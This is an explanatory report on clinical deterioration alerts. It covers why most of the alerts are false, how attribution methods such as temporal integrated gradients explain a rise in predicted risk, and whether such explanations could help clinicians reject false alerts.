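# Do explanations help clinicians spot false risk alerts, and how does explanation quality interact with model quality?

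## What are a risk alert, a false alert and an explanation of an alert?

Clinical early warning systems recalculate each hospital patient's risk of serious deterioration as new measurements enter the record. Deterioration usually means an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or a death on the ward. When the estimated risk, or the rise in it, passes a set threshold, the system sends a clinician a risk alert. Most patients who set off an alert do not go on to deteriorate, so the clinician has to decide, often in a hurry, whether to act on it or dismiss it. To try to make that decision easier, developers can attach an explanation, such as a list of the laboratory results that raised the estimated risk.

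In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, a paper written largely at Google, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) built explanations of this kind and asked an intensive-care doctor and two medical students to judge them. They left to future work whether explanations help clinicians identify false alerts, which they gave as one example of the wider problem of how model quality and explanation quality interact. Any answer depends on what counts as a false alert and as a good explanation, and both terms have several meanings.

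### From measurements to a response

In an invented example, a 70-year-old man is on a medical ward with pneumonia. At the noon round, he is breathing 18 times a minute with a systolic blood pressure of 128, and the model estimates his risk of deterioration at 0.14. By 6 p.m., he is breathing 24 times a minute, his oxygen saturation is 93% on supplementary oxygen, and his systolic blood pressure has fallen to 105. A doctor has also ordered a test for lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The model updates its estimate as each item enters his record, and the estimated risk is now 0.24.

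Whether that sets off an alert depends on the trigger rule. Hardt and colleagues' rule requires the risk to have grown by at least half since the doctor's last round and to have reached 0.2. The man's risk has grown by about 70%, so the system sends an alert. The researchers chose to require a rise, rather than only a high level, because many inpatients are at high risk throughout their stay, and repeated alerts about a persistent risk wear staff out.

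Simpler systems do the same job with a points chart. The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), the standard in English hospitals, gives points for each vital sign according to its distance from normal. On the chart in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, the man gets 2 points for his breathing rate, 2 for his oxygen saturation, 2 for the supplementary oxygen and 1 for his blood pressure. If his pulse, temperature and consciousness are normal, his total is 7, which calls for an emergency response with continuous monitoring. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) used 7 as the NEWS2 threshold when comparing the score with its own model at a hospital in Wigan, England. The chart leaves out laboratory results and age, and it gives 2 points for 24 breaths a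 minute even to a man who always breathes at that rate.

The alert goes to the ward nurse, the doctor on call or a rapid response team. They may respond by visiting the patient, ordering more tests, changing the treatment or calling intensive care, but when the alert arrives, nobody knows whether it is true.

### Why most alerts are false

Three measures describe how often a system is right. Sensitivity is the share of patients heading for the event who set off an alert. Specificity is the share of all other patients who don't set off an alert. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true, which matters most to a clinician who receives an alert.

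Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and that a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model catches 40 of the 50 and correctly stays silent for 855 of the 950. Yet of its 135 alerts only 40 are true, a PPV of about 30%. The cause is the size of the two groups. A 10% error rate among 950 patients yields more alerts than an 80% success rate among 50. With *p* for the share of patients who will deteriorate, the general formula is

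PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The same model's PPV changes with *p*. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, there would be 160 true and 80 false alerts, a PPV of 67%. If only 10 were, there would be 8 true and 99 false alerts, a PPV of 7%. A hospital can therefore use a good model and still get mostly false alerts when few patients deteriorate.

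The invented figures are close to real ones. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses of the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of stays, the patient was transferred from the ward to intensive care or died on the ward. Three of the scores are points charts: NEWS2, its predecessor NEWS and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three are proprietary models: eCARTv5, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the most widely used hospital record system in the United States. To compare the scores fairly, they set each score's moderate threshold to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5 and its high threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS of 7. The per-reading columns below give the share of readings above the threshold that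 preceded deterioration within 24 hours. The per-stay columns are calculated from the published counts by dividing the number of flagged patients who deteriorated at some point by the number of all flagged patients.

| Score | PPV per reading, moderate | PPV per reading, high | PPV per stay, moderate | PPV per stay, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 19% | 27% |
| NEWS | 9.5% | 19.1% | 12% | 22% |
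| NEWS2 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 13% | 22% |
| MEWS | 8.2% | 16.9% | 10% | 18% |
| Rothman Index | 6.9% | 16.6% | 15% | 27% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 6.3% | 14.5% | 11% | 24% |

At its high threshold, eCARTv5 flagged 76% of the patients who deteriorated and raised no alert for about 90% of the others, so the model in the 1,000-patient example is roughly as good as eCARTv5, the best of the six. eCARTv5's result calls for some caution, because Edelson also has a position at AgileMD, the company that obtained US clearance for eCART, and because the same score had PPVs of only 9% and 14% at nearly identical thresholds in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. More surprisingly, NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, did better overall than the Epic index and about as well as the Rothman Index.

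Rarity also explains the gap between the two pairs of columns. Calculating from the same data, about one reading in 90 fell within 24 hours of a deterioration, while one stay in 22 included a deterioration. The gap can be much wider. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates the risk of sepsis (organ damage from the body's response to infection) every 15 minutes. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, PPV per stay was between 13% and 26% across four US health systems. For single scores, with 4 to 12 hours allowed for sepsis to appear, it was between 2% and 5%. *P-WIN deployment* reports a PPV of 12% per admission and 4% per alert for the same model in a children's intensive care unit. To interpret a PPV, readers need to know whether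 the analysts counted stays, scores or alerts, and how long they allowed for the event to occur.

Raising the threshold improves PPV but misses more patients. Over three months, Joshi and colleagues' model had a PPV of 60% at its "red" level, against 16% for NEWS2, but it caught only 14% of deteriorations, against 38% for NEWS2. Those three months included only 86 events, and over a longer period the two PPVs fell to 39% and 11%. A high threshold doesn't guarantee a good PPV, either. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026) found that an Epic Deterioration Index of 60 or more at Vanderbilt had a PPV of 8% and caught 15% of events in the following 24 hours. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* tested five scores and found that requiring a PPV of just 10% reduced their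 sensitivity to between 28% and 42%.

Results from one hospital also transfer poorly to the next. The AUROC is a common measure of how well a score ranks patients. It is the probability that a patient who has the event scores higher than one who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled seven studies of the Epic Deterioration Index and found an AUROC of 0.79, with results ranging from 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one hospital.

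### Four things that "false" can mean

This report uses "false alert" strictly, to mean an alert for a patient who was not heading for the predicted event. Hospital records show whether the event happened, but not whether the patient was heading for it, so analysts usually count every alert without a later event as false.

When treatment works, a true alert can be counted as false. If the doctor gives the man with pneumonia fluids and a stronger antibiotic at half past six and he recovers, the record looks just as it would if he had never been in danger. A false alert can also be counted as true. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts both can help turn a doubtful patient into a recorded case. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although the recorded rate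 of sepsis did not change after the model went live.

Other alerts are true but give the team no new information. Edelson and colleagues say they do not know whether the six scores found deterioration that staff had missed. Arvelo and colleagues point out that nurses often see agitation or difficulty speaking before any measurement changes. Wong and colleagues made the most direct attempt to check, using an earlier endpoint: the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The model's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. This is decent evidence that many sepsis alerts arrive early, though a doctor may suspect sepsis for some time before ordering anything.

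Some alerts are true, and even new to the clinician, but leave nothing to do. For example, a frail patient may have an agreed ceiling of care, a decision that intensive care would not help. Joshi and colleagues suspect that such ceilings explain why greater age and frailty, oddly, lowered the predicted risk in their model. Transfer to intensive care was one of the events that counted as deterioration, and older, frailer patients were less likely to be transferred.

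A clinician may rightly dismiss a true alert because she is already treating the patient or because treatment would be futile. A researcher who sees only the dismissal cannot tell whether it was a mistake.

Useless alerts of any kind can contribute to alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to respond late, or not at all, after too many of them. In the usual course that Joshi and colleagues describe, alerts interrupt other work, staff lose trust in the system, and they begin to discount its alerts. They give the example of a patient with a chronically fast breathing rate who repeatedly sets off NEWS2 without getting any worse. Their study measured alerts, not fatigue, so this is more a description of the mechanism than a test of it. Hospitals can silence repeats, and when Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the total dropped substantially but PPV stayed low.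 Fatigue also makes staff less responsive to true and false alerts alike. In the 1,000-patient example, a tired clinician who ignores half of all alerts at random avoids about 48 false ones but misses 20 of the 40 true ones, and the alerts she still acts on are no more likely to be true than before. She needs discrimination, the ability to respond differently to true and false alerts.

### Kinds of explanation

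An explanation of the six o'clock alert might supply it, and could take several forms. A feature attribution gives each input a weight for its part in the prediction, and methods differ in how they compute the weights. For the man with pneumonia, it might give the new lactate test +0.05, breathing rate +0.04 and blood pressure +0.01, which add up to the rise from 0.14 to 0.24. A saliency map does the same for images. If the model also used his afternoon chest X-ray, the map would colour the regions that influenced the prediction, perhaps the base of the right lung. An explanation by similar cases would tell the doctor that 5 of the 20 past patients whose readings most resembled his went to intensive care within a day. A written explanation might read, "His risk has risen because his blood pressure is falling, which suggests that the pneumonia has led to sepsis."

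That sentence has plausibility, meaning that it convinces the person who reads it, because falling blood pressure is a textbook warning sign in a patient with pneumonia. But if the weights above accurately describe the calculation, blood pressure contributed a tenth of the rise and the mere existence of a lactate test contributed half. The sentence therefore lacks faithfulness, which is accuracy about what the model computed. The weights are invented, but a real model could have similar ones. Hardt and colleagues warn that a laboratory result often exists because a worried clinician ordered the test, and that the pattern of testing can be as revealing as the results.

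Explanation correctness means that the clinical statements are true of the patient, regardless of what the model computed. If the man does have sepsis, the sentence is correct but still unfaithful. If he doesn't, and his blood pressure fell because he took his usual blood pressure tablets, the sentence is both incorrect and unfaithful, though it reads just as well.

The reverse combination occurs in real data. Hardt and colleagues came across a patient whose tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, was a normal 500 ml, yet this value was associated with a high risk of death. Only patients on a ventilator have this measurement, and doctors tend to fix the volume at 500 ml in the more serious cases. An attribution that ranks "tidal volume 500 ml" first may be faithful, and the value is correct, but a doctor who reads it will probably think the model is broken.

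## How are explanations of alerts made and scored?

Hardt and colleagues came across that tidal volume while studying how to explain alerts in intensive care. A patient there can have dozens or hundreds of new results between one doctor's visit and the next. If an alert goes off in between, the doctor needs to know which few results raised the risk. Listing every abnormal result would not help much, because critically ill patients have many that are unrelated to the alert. The researchers therefore compared seven methods of choosing three recent results to show with each alert against choosing at random.

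### Why a rise in risk needs its own explanation

Most attribution methods explain one prediction at a time, by dividing the current risk among the current inputs. A rise in risk is the difference between two predictions, and the inputs that make the risk high may have little to do with why it rose. For a patient with long-standing kidney failure, most of the risk may come from his creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. If his creatinine has stayed the same all week, it does little to explain why his risk has doubled since noon. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Delta-XAI* that the same risk can be good or bad news depending on what it was before. A 50% chance of sepsis is good news for a patient who was at 90% and bad news for one who was at 10%.

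At least one hospital network has nonetheless used explanations of a patient's current risk to accompany alerts about a rise in risk. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes a red alert that goes out when a patient's risk of death, or its increase since the previous day, passes a threshold. The accompanying plots, made with the widely used attribution method SHAP, each explain one day's risk, so a doctor who gets an alert about a jump would have to compare two plots to work out what changed. The inputs that matter most to the current risk may not be the ones that recently changed. In a display from *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, breathing rate and pulse were among the three most important inputs for a patient with a 76.2% risk of sepsis, although neither seemed to have risen shortly before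 the prediction.

Kim and colleagues show that subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones is valid only for some methods. With others, the differences can be clinically implausible. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports that, in patients with circulatory failure, the attribution maps for one time step did not retain the contributions from earlier steps, so a reader could not follow how the warning signs had developed.

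### From gradients to a comparison with the last visit

The simplest attribution for a neural network is the input gradient. It measures how fast the risk at the time of the alert, *p*(*t*₁), would change if one earlier input, *x*ₜ, changed slightly:

weight of *x*ₜ = ∂*p*(*t*₁) / ∂*x*ₜ.

Over a long series of results, gradients tend to give the most weight to either the newest inputs or very old ones. Hardt and colleagues derived this for a simplified linear model, in which every new step multiplies the influence of earlier inputs by the same factor. If the factor is 0.9, a result that is 40 steps old keeps about 1.5% of its influence. If it is 1.1, the influence grows about 45-fold. Their remedy, time restriction, sets the weights of all inputs before the doctor's last visit (*t*₀) to zero and leaves later weights unchanged.

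Time restriction limits the explanation to new information, which leaves it incomplete. Kim and colleagues prove that, for suitable methods, a change in prediction is the sum of three parts: the effect of the newest readings, the change in the effect of readings the model already had, and the loss of the oldest readings as they drop out of the period the model covers. Time restriction keeps only the first part. For example, if yesterday's creatinine counts for more today because the patient has stopped passing urine, the explanation omits that shift.

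Gradients also fail where the risk has levelled off. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a patient whose temperature was 98°F at the doctor's last visit and is now 102°F. Suppose, using invented risks, that a model puts his risk at 0.10 up to 100°F, raises it evenly to 0.20 at 101°F and keeps it there at higher temperatures. At 102°F, a slight change in temperature doesn't change the risk, so the gradient is zero and the fever gets no weight, even though it doubled the risk.

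Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to correct this fault. The method starts from a baseline input, moves in a straight line to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance. With *b* for the baseline and *x̂* for the actual input, the weight is

*S*(*b*, *x̂*) = (*x̂* − *b*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*p*(*t*₁)/∂*x* d*α*, with the gradient evaluated at *x* = *αb* + (1 − *α*)*x̂*.

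For the patient with the fever, the distance is 4 degrees. The gradient is 0.1 per degree over one of those degrees and zero over the other three, so the average is 0.025. The weight is therefore 4 × 0.025 = 0.10, which is exactly how much the fever raised the risk. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the weights always add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline.

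The result therefore depends heavily on the baseline. For images, the baseline is often a black picture. For medical records, it is typically a row of zeros, which describes no patient. Hardt and colleagues' method, temporal integrated gradients, uses the patient's state at the last visit as the baseline. It leaves all results up to that visit unchanged and replaces each later result with the last value of the same test before the visit. In their example, a patient has four temperature readings, and the aim is to explain a change in risk between 1:30 and 3 p.m.

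| Temperature (°F) | Noon | 1 p.m. | 2 p.m. | 3 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 99 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.9 |
| Baseline | 99 | 100.1 | 100.1 | 100.1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The noon and 1 p.m. readings are the same in both rows, so the method gives them zero weight without needing a separate time restriction. If the invented model above uses only the latest temperature, the predicted risk rises from 0.11 to 0.19, and the method attributes the whole 0.08 increase to the 3 p.m. reading.

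The baseline also keeps the timing of every measurement, so if nurses took four temperatures, it contains four temperatures. The pattern of testing therefore gets no weight of its own. As a result, the weights no longer add up to the full rise since the last visit, because they leave out any part that came from the fact that a test was done. For the man with pneumonia, the new lactate test accounted for half of the rise. Temporal integrated gradients would give no weight to the fact that the test was done, and the doctor would see his breathing rate and blood pressure instead.

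### Time derivatives and odds ratios

A more direct method gives the network one result at a time and credits each result with the change in estimated risk when it arrives. These weights add up to the whole rise in risk, including any part that comes from the fact that a test was done. However, the network's output fluctuates from step to step, so Hardt and colleagues trained it with a penalty on the squared change between consecutive predictions. This removed much of the noise and kept the shape of the risk curve, but it also lowered the estimated risks. They call the resulting weights smoothed discrete-time derivatives.

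The odds ratio, which needs no network, compares the odds of death when a test result falls in a certain range with the odds when it falls outside that range. If 30 of every 100 temperatures above 102°F came from patients who died, compared with 8 of every 100 other temperatures, the odds ratio is (30/70) / (8/92), or about 4.9. The researchers also tried a similar statistic, which divides the risk in one range by the risk at an average value. They call it the Rothman index, after the work behind the proprietary score of that name. To make these statistics explain a rise in risk, they either applied time restriction or used "time-diffing", which subtracts the highest weight that the same test had before the last visit. With time-diffing, a heart rate that was just as fast this morning is not counted as a reason for the rise.

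### Forty alerts and three raters

Hardt and colleagues used more than 50,000 hospital stays of over 24 hours from MIMIC-III, a public research database of de-identified intensive-care records. They trained models to predict death in hospital, which happened in about 8% of stays. They assumed that the doctor finished her round 12 hours after admission and that the evening handover came at 24 hours. Between those times, they recalculated the risk every two hours and applied the alert rule, which triggered an alert if the risk had risen by at least half, to 0.2 or more. For rating, they randomly selected patients who had a first alert and at least 40 new events, reasoning that a doctor could read a shorter list without help.

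The researchers limited explanations to about 40 of the model's inputs, all vital signs and laboratory tests that clinicians find easy to interpret. They left out drugs because a drug can accompany a high risk without causing it. For example, doctors give norepinephrine to patients in shock, who often die, but the drug makes death less likely. *Explaining alerts from a pediatric risk prediction model using clinical text* (2025) describes another group's algorithm, which writes its explanations from a child's clinical notes.

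The intensive-care doctor and the two medical students rated 40 alerts between them and labelled more than 800 results. They had the patient's chart up to the round and saw the new results that the various methods had chosen, in random order. They rated each result on a five-point scale for how likely it was to indicate that the patient had got worse since the round. The instructions gave a 5 to a rise in lactate from 1.4 to 3, but only a 4 to a breathing rate of 32, because staff record breathing rates inconsistently. A result rated 4 or 5 counted as correct.

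The score was precision, the share of chosen laboratory results and vital signs that the raters counted as correct. Machine-learning researchers also use "precision" to mean PPV, which is the share of alerts that are correct. The right-hand column of the table comes from a second test, on kidney injury.

| Method | Mortality alerts: precision of top three results (95% interval) | Kidney injury: precision of top result |
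|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 (0.16–0.33) | 0.10 |
| Gradients, time-restricted | 0.31 (0.23–0.39) | 0.52 |
| Attention, time-restricted | 0.33 (0.23–0.43) | 0.30 |
| Smoothed time derivatives | 0.40 (0.30–0.50) | 0.47 |
| Odds ratio, time-diffed | 0.52 (0.39–0.63) | 0.40 |
| Rothman index, time-diffed | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 0.44 |
| Odds ratio, time-restricted | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 0.53 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 (0.47–0.68) | 0.55 |

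(Attention weights are numbers that some networks compute to combine information from earlier steps into a prediction.)

With temporal integrated gradients, raters saw an average of 1.7 of the three results as signs of worsening, compared with 0.7 with random choice. That is a real improvement, but the method's lead over the odds ratio is small, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. Because every method was tested on the same 40 alerts, a patient-by-patient comparison might have distinguished the methods better, but the researchers did not report one.

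The near-tie is evidence against treating precision as a measure of faithfulness. The odds ratio is calculated from counts over the whole database and doesn't depend on what any network computed, yet its precision was about the same as that of the best method that does. The smoothed derivatives account for the entire rise in their own model's risk, but scored only 0.40. Leftover noise may explain the low score, but the raters were also looking for signs of illness, and a faithful explanation of a model's calculation can include other things.

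The case of one patient with suspected sepsis shows a difference between the methods that the averages hide. The patient's risk rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. This relative rise of 38% is too small for the alert rule, so the figures may come from an explaining model and not from the one that sent the alerts. The explanation from the time-diffed odds ratio listed a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The rater accepted the temperature and the urine output, although both had been abnormal before. The oxygen level was probably included because patients on ventilators often have such high readings. The explanation from temporal integrated gradients listed low urine output, a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean blood pressure of 74. Neither pressure was low enough by itself to require emergency action, but they had been at 72 and 95 for hours, and the rater found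 all three results convincing. The attending physician who reviewed the case concluded that the odds ratio is good at finding very abnormal values, while temporal integrated gradients seem better at finding departures from what is normal for the patient. This is plausible, but one case can't establish it.

### A test with a known answer

Hardt and colleagues' second test used a task where the right explanation follows from a definition rather than from raters' opinions. A patient counted as having acute kidney injury if creatinine had risen by at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours, or if urine output had stayed below a set rate for six hours. The model only had to detect the injury, not predict it, and an explanation was correct if its top result was any recent creatinine or urine value. On 100 randomly chosen positive examples, temporal integrated gradients were correct 55% of the time. The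 margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the method is clearly better than attention but not clearly better than plain gradients or the time-restricted odds ratio.

In the 45 failures, even the best method ranked another feature above the one used to define kidney injury. The attribution may have been wrong, or it may have been right because the network had learned to detect kidney injury from related signs, such as urea or potassium. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same difficulty with images and could not think of an empirical test that distinguished errors in the attribution method from errors in the model.

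In a newer and more disturbing example, *TRIAGE* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a model that predicts death in intensive care. For a patient who survived, the explanation listed full consciousness as a bad sign and a low bicarbonate level, which can mean that the blood is too acidic, as a good one. For a patient who died, it listed a very high white-cell count and very high urea as good signs. These cases show that a method with sound mathematical properties can produce explanations that a clinician would immediately reject, and that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the method or the model is at fault. How often this happens is unclear, because both cases were selected for a paper that promotes a rival method.

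### Scoring without clinicians

Much of the later work tests faithfulness by deletion. Researchers remove the inputs with the highest weights, one at a time, and measure how much the prediction changes. A large change means that those inputs matter to the model. Kim and colleagues used tests of this kind to compare 14 existing methods, which they had adapted to explain changes in prediction. Integrated gradients often beat more recent methods, and a new version that uses the patient's own recent past as its baseline did better still. That supports the central idea of temporal integrated gradients, this time with faithfulness as the standard.

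Deletion also has a weakness, because the score depends on what replaces the deleted value. When Kim and colleagues tested the same attributions on MIMIC-III, the deletion score was 28.12 with zeros, 14.85 with average values and 12.98 with the previous value carried forward. Zeros create patients unlike any in the training data, and that alone can change the model's output sharply.

Two well-regarded methods can disagree about even a simple model. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) explains the latest change in risk with Shapley values. It adds the new measurements in many different orders and averages the effect of each. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which Shapley values and integrated gradients differ. In their example, a model's output is the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs start at 0, and one rises to 1 and the other to 3, so the output rises to 1. Integrated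 gradients give all the credit to the first input because it was the smaller one throughout, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Both sets of weights add up to the rise in output, so a clinician could see a different list of causes for the same alert from the same model, depending on which method the developer chose.

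### Explaining one model's alert with another model

Hardt and colleagues used one network to decide when to send an alert, and used gradient methods to explain separate networks that they had trained on laboratory results and vital signs. They did this to separate the quality of the alerts from the quality of the explanations. They applied every method to the same 40 alerts, which made the comparison fair, but they acknowledge that the explanations "may not be faithful to the alerts".

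None of the explanation methods in the study could choose drugs or notes. If the alerting model had responded to a new drug or a phrase in a doctor's note, the methods would still have returned three laboratory results or vital signs, and the raters would have marked these correct if they looked worrying.

It is hard to say how far two models' explanations diverge in practice. *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction* (2019) compared two models' attribution weights for one patient, on the four measurements where they differed most. The weights generally pointed in the same direction, but one model's changed smoothly over time while the other's jumped abruptly even when the measurements had hardly moved. Agreement on direction might be enough for a static explanation. But an alert about a rise in predicted risk can result from such a jump, and a smoother model would then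 have no corresponding change to explain.

### What a high score would mean on a false alert

The raters never judged whether an alert was true. They rated single results, and a 5 meant that the result was a clear sign that the patient's risk had risen, even if not by much. Hardt and colleagues averaged precision over all 40 alerts and did not report how many of the patients died. Some of the alerts, perhaps most, were probably false, because if the model's estimates were accurate, four out of five patients with a risk of 0.2 would survive. The kidney test contained no false alerts, since every example was a patient who met the definition.

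When an alert is false, the explanation with the higher score can be the more misleading one. Suppose the alert for the man with pneumonia was false because his blood pressure had fallen from his usual tablets and he was breathing fast after walking back from the bathroom. An explanation that listed his breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure would probably score 3 out of 3, since each is a recognized sign of worsening, but it would also give the doctor three reasons to act on the alert. An explanation that listed his breathing rate, a normal potassium and a normal platelet count would score 1 out of 3, but with so little evidence of worsening, she might suspect that nothing much was wrong.

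Patients this ill have many worrying results. Random choice had a precision of 0.24, so if that share held for all new results, a patient with 40 of them would have about ten that a rater would accept, and an explanation needs only three. A method that is good at finding alarming values could therefore score well on both true and false alerts, and its explanations would not help the clinician tell them apart.

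A more favourable reading of high precision on a false alert is that the explanation correctly pointed to a less serious problem. A patient can get worse without dying, so an alert that is false by the study's endpoint may still deserve a visit. To find out which reading fits, the researchers could have compared precision for patients who died with precision for those who survived. A clear difference would have suggested that the explanations carried some information about whether the alert was true. But with perhaps ten deaths among 40 alerts, the margin of error for the patients who died would have been about twice as wide as the one in the table.

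Later checks of this kind still leave out false alerts. *TIMING* (2025), which refines integrated gradients for time series, compares its attributions for MIMIC-III patients with medical knowledge, but it interprets only true positives and true negatives. In the true positives, high lactate stands out, as a doctor would expect. In the true negatives, the paper treats low blood pressure as a sign of stability and cites medical literature to support this, although in Hardt and colleagues' sepsis case a fall in blood pressure was a reason for urgent evaluation. With enough literature to choose from, a reader can find a clinical justification for almost any attribution. A false alert would be a harder test, because the clinician would have to reject the alert despite a convincing explanation.

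Hardt and colleagues wrote that only a user study in a clinical setting could determine whether their results would translate into useful explanations for clinical decisions. They added that, before any deployment, further work would have to ensure that the explanations were reliable, did not mislead and did not create unjustified trust. They left the question of false alerts for future work.

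## How could an explanation help a clinician reject a false alert?

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen have worked with software that analyses each call and alerts them if it detects a likely cardiac arrest, but does not explain its alerts. Fewer than 1 in 100 calls involve a cardiac arrest. In a randomized trial, dispatchers with the alerts did not recognize a significantly larger share of cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them. Those with the alerts rarely responded to them adequately, even though they knew how well the software had performed. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) suspect that dispatchers did not trust the alerts, because many were false and the software did not show which part of the conversation had triggered them. A dispatcher therefore had no easy way to judge whether a particular alert was right. It is easy to see why people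 expect explanations to help, but the trial cannot show that they would have, because the software gave none.

### What an explanation could expose

Amann and colleagues review the argument that explanations can help clinicians judge whether to trust an output and check that the model is not relying on artefacts or noise. This might work on a ward in at least four ways, illustrated below with invented patients.

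The alert may be based on a faulty measurement. A nurse gets an alert for a woman recovering from hip surgery, and the explanation lists an oxygen saturation of 79% as the top factor. The woman is chatting to her neighbour and has a healthy colour. The nurse finds the probe half off the woman's finger, reattaches it and gets a reading of 97%.

The model may have treated a chronic value as new. For example, a man with severe lung disease arrives from another hospital, and his first oxygen saturation reading on the ward is 89%. His new record has no earlier readings, but his doctor knows that his saturation has been about 89% for years. This mistake is most likely soon after a patient arrives, because a trigger rule that requires a rise in risk should ignore a value that hasn't changed since the last round.

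A reading may also have changed because of treatment. For example, an alert for a young woman with asthma might list a pulse of 125, and the nurse might remember that ten minutes earlier she gave the patient salbutamol, an inhaled drug that speeds up the heart. Hardt and colleagues left drugs out of their explanations, so a display like theirs would show the pulse but not the salbutamol, and the nurse would have to connect the two herself.

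Some alerts rest on very little evidence. For example, a man's estimated risk rises from 0.13 to 0.21, and the explanation attributes the whole rise to a single breathing rate of 26 and notes that the day's blood results are missing. The nurse can count his breaths again for a full minute before calling anyone.

The same reasoning can lead a clinician to dismiss a true alert. The young woman's pulse may be fast because her asthma is getting worse, and the explanation would look the same.

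### The FDA's condition of independent review

US regulators have adopted a version of this claim. Under a 2016 law, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exemption. One of the four conditions is that the software is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output flag anything unusual in the individual patient's data, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. A display that followed this advice might well have flagged the saturation of 79% and the missing blood results.

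However, the FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation independently. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The FDA's examples of software that fails the condition include an alert for sepsis and an alert that detects deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings. Both remain medical devices under the agency's oversight, partly because the decisions they support are urgent.

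In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington points out that the FDA has still not made clear when a decision counts as time-critical. An alert that gives a doctor an hour to respond could be classified either way, although the two examples suggest that the FDA would treat most ward alerts as time-critical. The guidance is non-binding and is meant to settle which software the FDA oversees. It is not evidence that clinicians who review the basis of an alert reject more false alerts.

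### An explanation adds no new fact about the patient

In the first three bedside examples, the explanation lacked the fact that showed the alert was false. The nurse saw the loose probe, the doctor knew the man's history, and the nurse remembered the salbutamol. Explanations that software computes from the model and the patient's recorded data generally have this limitation, because two patients with identical records get identical explanations, even if only one of them will be in intensive care by morning.

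Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this observation into a theorem. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each outcome is for every possible combination of data, and who always chooses the action with the best expected result. Let *X* be the patient's data, *Ŷ* the model's prediction and *Z* the explanation, and let *R* be the average value of her decisions when she has the information in brackets. Then

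*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

The explanation is a function of the data and the prediction, so the clinician could already have worked out everything in it. If *X* includes all of the model's inputs, the prediction is redundant too, and *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*) = *R*(*X*).

By that second result, the alert itself is as useless to an ideal clinician as its explanation. Real clinicians are far from this ideal. Hospitals use these models because no doctor can work out a patient's exact risk from 40 new results. The theorem therefore leaves room for explanations to help, but it limits how they can do so. As Guo and colleagues put it, offering an explanation assumes that people do not make ideal use of the information they already have.

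An explanation may help when the clinician knows something the model does not, as with the loose probe and the salbutamol. She can also learn something about the model from an explanation, even if she learns nothing new about the patient. For example, if the doctor who ordered the lactate test for the man with pneumonia learns that her own order produced half of the rise, she should not treat the alert as an independent second opinion.

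An explanation could also help by directing attention. A doctor with three minutes to review 40 results may overlook the one that matters, and an explanation that lists three could point her to it. But the same list could draw her attention away from reassuring results it leaves out. Amann and colleagues also cite evidence that people can be worse at noticing a model's errors when the model is transparent, possibly because they have too much information to process.

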